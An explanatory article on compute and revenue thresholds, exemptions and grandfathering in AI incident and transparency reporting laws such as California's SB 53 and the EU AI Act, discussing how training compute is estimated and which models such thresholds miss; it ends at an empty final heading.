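# Thresholds, exemptions and grandfathering in mandatory AI incident and compute reporting

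## What reporting laws ask for and how their scope is drawn

Mandatory AI reporting laws require companies that develop AI to give a public authority or the public information about their models and the harm those models do. The European Union adopted the AI Act, its general statute on AI, in 2024. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that closely resemble it.

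The three state laws concern frontier models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of these arithmetic operations used in training is called training compute. A foundation model learns from broad data and can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Each law limits who must report, which events or models they must report on, and from what date. These limits largely determine what the authority will know. Laws set them because no company could report everything and no public office could read it all.

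### Reporting an event and reporting a model

A reporting law can require reports on something that happened or on something that exists, and SB 53 requires both. Its full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer, meaning a person who trains a model above the compute threshold, must report any critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

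A separate duty to describe models applies even when nothing has gone wrong. A developer that releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. SB 53 places further duties on large frontier developers, defined as those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months.

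A missing report is easier to detect for a large model than for an incident. A developer knows in advance that it is about to release a large model, and the release is usually public, so an outsider can work out who should have filed and check whether they did. New York and Illinois make this easier by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement giving their owners, addresses and contacts, and the authority in each state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Nobody can list expected incidents in the same way. If an office receives no incident reports in a year, it cannot tell from that alone whether nothing reportable happened or somebody failed to notice or report an incident.

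The three state statutes require "compute reporting" only in a loose sense. They use training compute to determine which developers are covered but don't require developers to declare the figure, although the New York and Illinois authorities may ask for further information in the disclosure statement. The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a declaration, since a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks if its general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP.

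In the states, the compute threshold also limits which incidents must be reported, since a critical safety incident is reportable only if it concerns a frontier model. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, caused several deaths, these laws would not require its developer to report the incident to any of the three states. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report such cases voluntarily, but the amended New York law has no such clause.

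### Four devices that fix the scope

A *threshold* is the size, severity or quantity above which a report is required. For example, travellers who bring more than $10,000 in cash into the United States must declare it. The 10^26 line and the $500 million line are both thresholds. The first applies to the model and the second to the company.

An *exemption* frees an actor, model or event from a report that the threshold would otherwise require. A city that makes dog owners register their animals might exempt the owners of guide dogs, but its register would then no longer show how many dogs the city has. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

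*Grandfathering* means applying lighter or later duties to things that existed before a rule took effect. For example, a car built before a seat-belt law can often still be driven without belts. In AI law, grandfathering usually means a later deadline, as in the EU AI Act for general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025.

A *baseline* is the earlier value against which a change is measured. A state that requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model needs one, because the requirement cannot be applied until someone decides which earlier version to compare against and how much change counts. All three state laws leave much of this to the companies by requiring a large frontier developer to describe in its own framework how it decides that a modification is big enough to disclose.

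Thresholds, exemptions and grandfathering affect one another. An exemption matters only for cases that meet the threshold, and a developer that keeps changing a grandfathered model will eventually face the question of which baseline version to measure the changes against.

### What a higher or lower line costs

All four devices involve the same trade-off. A wide scope adds costs and produces reports that nobody reads, while a narrow one leads to missing reports, which can be mistaken for safety. California's legislature recorded both concerns in its findings. It wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

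An invented example shows how the errors change. Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year, and 10 are important enough that the authority would want to act on them. The developer can calculate a severity score for each event when it happens. Important events tend to score high, but a few look trivial at first.

| Position of the line | Reports | Important events reported | Important events missed | Useless reports |
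|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No line: report everything | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Low | 400 | 10 | 0 | 390 |
| Middle | 100 | 8 | 2 | 92 |
| High | 20 | 4 | 6 | 16 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches four more important events but adds 76 useless reports, or 19 for each event. Lowering it from middle to low catches the last two, but adds 149 useless reports for each. Removing the threshold adds another 600 reports and catches nothing new. If *m* is the harm from missing an important event and *c* is the burden of writing and reading a useless report, the first step is worthwhile when *m* > 19*c* and the second when *m* > 149*c*. The best argument for a low threshold is that a missed event might be a catastrophe, and catching it would probably be worth 149 useless reports.

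It assumes, however, that someone reads the reports. Suppose the office has enough staff to study 200 reports a year and chooses at random when more arrive. With no line, it can expect to find only 2 of the 10 important events (10 × 200/1,000). It can expect to find 5 with the low line, 8 with the middle line and 4 with the high line. On these figures, the low line leaves more important events unnoticed than the middle one does, even though all 10 have been reported. A real office would sort its reports by apparent urgency and do better than chance. Such sorting is itself a kind of threshold, but it happens after filing, so the office can go back to a report it first passed over.

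How well a measure tracks importance matters as much as where the reporting threshold is set. If the measure were unrelated to importance, a threshold that cut the number of reports by 90 percent would also exclude about 90 percent of the important events. Moving the threshold reduces one error, either missing important events or collecting reports of unimportant ones, but increases the other. A better measure can reduce both. The same applies to models, where training compute is the measure.

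A threshold that is too low is also easier to notice than one that is too high. The authority receives the useless reports, and companies complain about having to write them, but an event below the threshold does not appear in the authority's records. An authority that adjusts its rules mainly in response to complaints would therefore probably raise its thresholds over time, whether or not that is wise.

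### The regimes in late 2026

The three state laws now use identical compute and revenue thresholds, but New York adopted them only after amending its original act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that act, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, S8828, which she signed in 2026, brought the act close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the bill replaced a compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group of developers subject to the heavier duties.

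Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states in more detail.

The EU AI Act sets separate incident-reporting duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's upper class of models, and for providers of high-risk AI systems. The high-risk category depends on use and includes systems for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring, as well as safety components of regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

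| Regime | Who is covered | Compute line | Revenue line | Recipient of reports | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with added duties for large ones | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million, for the added duties | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million, for the added duties | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
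| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with added duties for large ones | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million, for the added duties | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; for incidents, also the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | None | European Commission and its AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
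| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | None | None | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

SB 53 is the only one of the state laws in operation at the end of 2026. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law in effect for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The New York and Illinois laws set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year.

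The revenue threshold also determines who can be fined for failing to report, which the table does not show. In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face a civil penalty if they don't. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. A young company with a very large model and modest revenue must report but does not face this penalty, so its reporting will depend more on its goodwill.

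At the beginning of December 2026, the United States had no general federal duty to report AI incidents or training compute. Federal agencies do require incident reports in particular sectors, such as medical devices and road vehicles, and those requirements can cover products that contain AI. For frontier models themselves, the administration has largely preferred voluntary safeguards. Several bipartisan bills that would require incident reporting had not become law when Tam surveyed them in *United States* for the law firm Baker McKenzie in late 2026.

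California and New York may designate a federal text with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's incident rules. In Illinois, the federal text must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk and independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

The most likely candidate is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would cover only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same threshold the states use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in incident reporting, risk transparency and third-party audits. In November Trahan published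 an outline of a new version that would preserve more protective state laws. According to a Politico account summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), that version would also widen incident reporting, and Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

The thresholds and exemptions in state laws stand until Congress acts. Federal attempts to override them over the preceding year were mainly an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator said he was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and a privacy advocate did not expect one in that time either (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption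 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The head of a technology trade association expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

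## Setting a compute threshold: what is counted and where the line goes

A drafter writing a compute threshold must decide what quantity to measure, which work counts toward it, where to set the threshold, and whether a developer must also meet some other test.

The EU AI Act and SB 53 both set their thresholds in training compute. This is an amount, like the distance a car has travelled, but people easily confuse it with a speed. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the California bill, makes this mistake when it describes the covered companies as those with access to 10^26 operations per second. The words "per second" do not appear in the statute, and a company would need roughly 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach that speed.

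Total compute is useful because it combines two things that make a model more capable: the number of parameters (its adjustable values) and the amount of training data. A law that used them separately would need a threshold for each. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using compute, though they also describe it as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

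Both regimes also address numerical precision. Developers can train faster by using less precise numbers, and a rule that discounted low-precision operations would count less compute for the same training run. The Commission counts operations of every precision equally. SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integers.

### Two ways to estimate the total

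Nobody counts the operations one by one. The Commission lets providers use any method that is accurate enough and describes two.

The architecture-based method starts from the design of the model. For a large language model of the ordinary "dense" kind, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads. The 6 comes from the way these models learn. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

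Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, are good test cases because both companies published the necessary figures. Llama has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

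| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |

The Commission uses the lowest of these thresholds, 10^23, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. By these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 has the ordinary duties of a general-purpose model in the EU, and Llama 3.1 405B falls in the higher class, models with systemic risk. Neither is a frontier model in California, New York or Illinois, where Llama would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to qualify.

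The DeepSeek estimate counts only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of its network. Putting all 671 billion of its parameters into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25, well over the EU's upper line. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for some dense models. Their general rule is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. A parameter that a token never reaches performs no operations for it, so the lower figure is correct. Many recent models have this design, and a law that defined compute as "6 × parameters × tokens" would overstate their compute, by a factor of 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

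The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve. The Commission's example is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for each chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The weak point is utilisation, which depends on how well the engineers keep the chips busy. At 35 percent, the same chip-hours would give 4.6 × 10^23.

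An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company owns can use this method to judge whether a claim is plausible. For instance, a cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40 percent utilisation would need about 70 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations estimated for Llama. A company that ran such a cluster for six months and declared only 10^25 operations would need to explain why the figure was so low.

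### Error and timing

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. Providers must record their assumptions and the uncertainties. The margin matters only near a threshold. The estimate for Llama could be 30 percent too high and the model would still be over 10^25, but a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the EU's upper threshold.

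A margin this wide seems reasonable because the provider has to make the estimate before it has finished training the model. The Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Companies must reserve chips far in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. If the planned total is above 10^25, the two-week period for notifying the Commission starts then, possibly months before the model exists. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. If the planned total is below the line, the provider must keep tracking compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, since later training by the same provider adds to the total and can push the model over the line after its release.

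SB 53 also counts planned compute, so a person becomes a frontier developer when they start training a model and intend to use more than 10^26 operations. But AGORA's text of the statute doesn't specify how to estimate compute or what margin of error is allowed, which leaves a company near the threshold to choose its own method and margin. This is less serious than it would be in the EU, because California does not require companies to report the figure, but it would matter in a dispute over whether a company should have reported an incident.

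### What goes into the total

Pre-training used to account for nearly all of a model's compute, so it made little difference what else a law counted. Developers now use much more compute for later stages, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results). They also use models to write training material, known as synthetic data, for other models.

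SB 53 defines the compute total in one sentence, in section 22757.11(i)(2). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The Commission starts from a broader principle, that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and then lists particular cases.

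| Work | EU guidelines, for the 10^25 line | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Not mentioned as such |
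| Training a "parent" model that teaches this one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models and other helpers | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |

A developer must count the compute used to generate data it later discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have found the best 10 without generating the rest.

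A hypothetical case shows how much these rules can matter. A company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 operations. To produce part of that text, it generated 3 trillion tokens with a 200-billion-parameter model and kept a tenth of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, since the model is not being trained, so this adds 1.2 × 10^24. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add another 6 × 10^23. The total is 1.02 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission.

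If the company had to count only the tokens it kept, its total would be about 9.1 × 10^24, which is under the line. Putting the synthetic data on a public website would also bring it under, to 9.0 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other text on the internet. That reason is sensible when somebody else produced the data, but weaker when the developer generated it and knows exactly how much compute that took. The differences between these totals also fall within the 30 percent margin. Detailed counting rules make totals more comparable between companies, but a total near the line remains uncertain.

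Excluding the parent model from the count probably matters more. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. This is one way capable models can stay below a threshold.

Under the guidelines, the list above applies to the 10^25 line. For the 10^23 line, providers count only compute that directly changes the model's parameters, which excludes generating synthetic data. A provider with a model between the lines may therefore need two totals, one to decide whether the model is general-purpose and another to decide whether it might pose systemic risk.

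### Where the numbers came from

The Commission based the 10^23 threshold on existing models. A recital in the AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general-purpose, so the Commission estimated the compute of eight models of roughly that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22, for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to 6.5 × 10^23, for one with 1 billion, which shows that size alone predicts compute poorly. In its public consultation, the Commission had proposed a lower threshold, based partly on several small models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. It raised the figure after deciding that the Act was not meant to cover models of that kind.

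The Act itself sets the line at 10^25 operations and presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Outside researchers have estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators settled the text in December 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the line was just below the frontier of the time.

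*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, by which time a threshold set at the frontier covers models with a tenth of the leaders' compute. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold, but the Act has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

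The 10^26 line appeared in American policy in October 2023, when President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. The order thus varied the compute threshold by type of danger, which none of the three state laws does.

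It also required companies to report computing clusters with fast connections between the machines and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, which corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at this threshold would need 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. The hardware threshold therefore complemented the one for models, because the government would have known who owned machines that could train a reportable model in about a month.

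In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the following six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari treats the order as proof that government can administer compute-based reporting, but adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to deceive. Even the first claim rests on limited experience, because the order lasted less than 15 months and quarterly reporting never began.

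The 10^26 figure stayed in use after the order ended. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, combined it with a training cost of more than $100 million. SB 53 kept the compute figure, and New York and Illinois now use it too. In its July analysis, the Assembly committee explained the choice by noting that it matches SB 1047 and is ten times the EU figure. Following precedent is practical, since a company can do one calculation for several laws, but it is not evidence that danger begins at 10^26.

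### How many models are above each line

The best-known forecast is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected growth in AI investment and how companies divide their compute among models, and estimated that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would have passed 10^25 and 45 to 148 would have passed 10^26 (90 percent intervals). They expected the number of new models above each line to rise every year. In their median forecast, a moving line set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

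An early count was consistent with this. In June 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. The count came only about two months after the forecast, so it is more a starting point than a test. Such counts are also uncertain, because many leading companies no longer publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it from chips, training time and performance. An authority that receives declarations could produce a better count than any now available. The Commission can do this for the 10^25 line, but the states cannot.

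The forecasts weaken the argument that a high threshold is needed to keep regulators from being overwhelmed, since a public office could keep a basic record of even 306 models over several years. The stronger argument for a high threshold is the burden on companies, because an EU provider with a model above 10^25 FLOP must also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and protect it against theft. A legislature that only wanted to know which large models exist could set a much lower threshold with little extra work for anyone.

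### Adding a second test

A compute threshold alone would cover some models that nobody is worried about. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^23 operations counts as general-purpose only if it can also generate text, speech, images or video and is good at a wide range of tasks. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, which does not qualify. California's SB 53 similarly covers only foundation models, so a chess program would not be a frontier model there however much compute went into it.

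The revenue test caused more argument in California. In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee then added a requirement of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue, to avoid burdening small start-ups. It took the figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published that month.

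By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The second committee analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended.

| Version | Compute test | Money test | What the money test decided |
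|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Above 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Whether the bill covered the model |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Above 10^26 | None | – |
| SB 53, with the committee's July amendments | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $100 million | Whether the company had any of the duties of a large developer |
| SB 53, September 2025 and as enacted | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Whether the company had the heavier duties |

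The last change reduced what the state learns from mid-sized companies but gave it some information about small ones. Under the July version, a company with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue would have had no duty to report incidents. The final version requires it to report them and to produce a short transparency report, because the legislature created a lower tier that depends on compute alone. The higher revenue line moved a company with $300 million in revenue from the full set of duties to this shorter one.

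Accountants already calculate revenue, and because SB 53 uses the preceding calendar year, a company knows on 1 January whether it meets the test. Including affiliates' revenue prevents a large group from avoiding the test by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary. But a revenue test can miss a new AI company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sells much. SB 1047's cost test would have taken account of that spending, but training costs are harder to compare than revenue, since a company that owns its chips and one that rents them may pay very different amounts for the same run.

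### Is compute a good first filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best metric now available for picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Compute rises roughly with capability, and developers can't easily reduce it without giving up some capability. They can also calculate it cheaply before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. Supporters of compute thresholds rarely claim that compute measures danger, and Heim and Koessler don't think it should determine on its own what safety measures a developer must take.

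*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, reached a similar but less favourable conclusion about compute thresholds. If governments use them at all, they may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny". Similar measures, such as dataset size or training cost, are harder to compare across companies. The report also advised legislators to make it possible to replace the metric as well as update the number.

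Compute is harder to verify in practice than supposed. Large training runs are hard to hide completely because they need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, but Ansari points out that no government has an independent technical means of verifying the compute figures that companies report. This hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold, because outside estimates would expose a false claim, but the authority largely has to take the company's word for a model just above the threshold.

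The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that governments' current thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Better data and training methods let newer, smaller models outperform older, larger ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023). By the 6 × P × D formula, training Llama took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than a fifth of the roughly 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, and training compute does not include this extra work. Hooker would prefer thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other measures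 of risk.

Governor Newsom made a related objection in his veto message on SB 1047, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold. The two positions are compatible if one accepts the filter argument, because a crude test is easier to defend when it triggers mostly disclosure, as in SB 53, than when it triggers shutdown requirements and heavy penalties, as in SB 1047.

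The California report itself contains some of the best evidence for Hooker's view. It names DeepSeek's R1 among the most capable models of March 2025. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose estimated pre-training compute is about a thirtieth of the threshold California adopted six months later.

The filter argument answers only half of this objection. Closer review can clear harmless models above the line, but it doesn't cover dangerous models below the line. A compute threshold is therefore a safe first filter only if it is low enough to include nearly every model of concern, or if the authority has another way to bring in models that fall below it.

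The EU has procedures for correcting both errors. A provider that notifies the Commission can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should leave the upper class. It must supply the evidence and cannot rely on its safeguards. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's published answers to providers. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. In California, a developer above 10^26 cannot ask for an individual exception, and no state office can add a model below that threshold unless the legislature changes the law.

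## Which developers and models a compute threshold misses

A law that uses a training compute threshold will miss capable models that took little compute to train. It will also miss large training runs that nobody detects, and it may be hard to enforce against developers in other countries. These gaps differ in size, and fixing one can leave another open.

### Capability without training compute

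For several years developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited regulators. They could track scarce chips and electricity to see who was scaling up, and they could roughly predict how capable the next model would be from "scaling laws", which relate a model's inputs to its performance.

Inference compute is the computation a model does while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before replying, and more time improves its results on many tasks. Game-playing programs showed the effect earlier. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played Go far better when it could search through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone. The program's training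 compute was the same in both cases.

No compute threshold takes account of inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference. The comparison leaves out the American state laws, but SB 53 has the same gap because it counts only training and later modifications.

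*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four ways a model can gain capability without a matching rise in training compute, one of which is inference.

| Route | What it means | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training a finished model further | A general gain of about 2 percent once fine-tuning reaches some 15 percent of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15 percent |
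| Reuse | Using one trained model to help train another, as in distillation | Up to 10 times less compute | Lower the threshold tenfold for such models, or cover every model whose "teacher" is above it |
| Expansion | Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76 percent less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth for such models |
| Extra inference | Computing more for each answer | About 100 times less training compute for the same performance; 1,000 to 10,000 times less in mathematics and coding | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

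These estimates are rough because most come from experiments designed for other purposes. The first route matters less now than when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, since both the Commission's guidelines and SB 53 count a developer's own fine-tuning. Both also seem to count each stage of an expanded model, so expansion would help a developer stay under a threshold only through the compute it saves, a factor of about four at most.

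A larger gap arises when a developer uses a parent model to train a smaller one. The Commission lets a provider leave out the compute that went into the parent, and SB 53 doesn't mention that compute. In California, a company that trains both models is still a frontier developer if the parent passed 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the parent. The state would have to find out that the parent exists, however. If a different company trains the smaller model, that company may have no duties.

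Extra inference has the largest estimated effect, but it is expensive. To cut training computation by a factor of 100, a developer must typically use 100 to 1,000 times more computation on every answer. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore doubt that many companies would use inference to escape a threshold. It would better suit someone who needs a few very good answers than a company with millions of users.

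### GPT-5 as a test case

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that ordinary commercial decisions can create gaps in a compute threshold's coverage without any attempt at evasion. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier.

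Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the difference to post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it lacked the time and chips for the necessary experiments and faced pressure from competitors.

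Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure that Rahman (2026) uses as a benchmark in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* This is well above the EU threshold but only two-thirds of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The estimate is uncertain, and GPT-5 would count as a frontier model in those states if the true figure were about 52 percent higher. If the estimate is right, California's SB 53 would not have required a transparency report for GPT-5 even if the law had been in force when GPT-5 was released in August 2025. Nor would it have required a report to the state if GPT-5 had been involved in a critical safety incident.

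OpenAI would probably still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, even though its new flagship model would have fallen below the threshold. A commentator's estimate in *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies that GPT-4.5 took about 3 to 6 × 10^26 operations.

Smaller models can also fall below the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that small models can be very capable. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding only months after o1 appeared.

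The fall in training compute may have been temporary. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and developers could then no longer expand it cheaply. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though a shortage of good training data could prevent that. A threshold may therefore miss leading models one year and cover them the next, even if the law doesn't change.

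### Training spread over many sites

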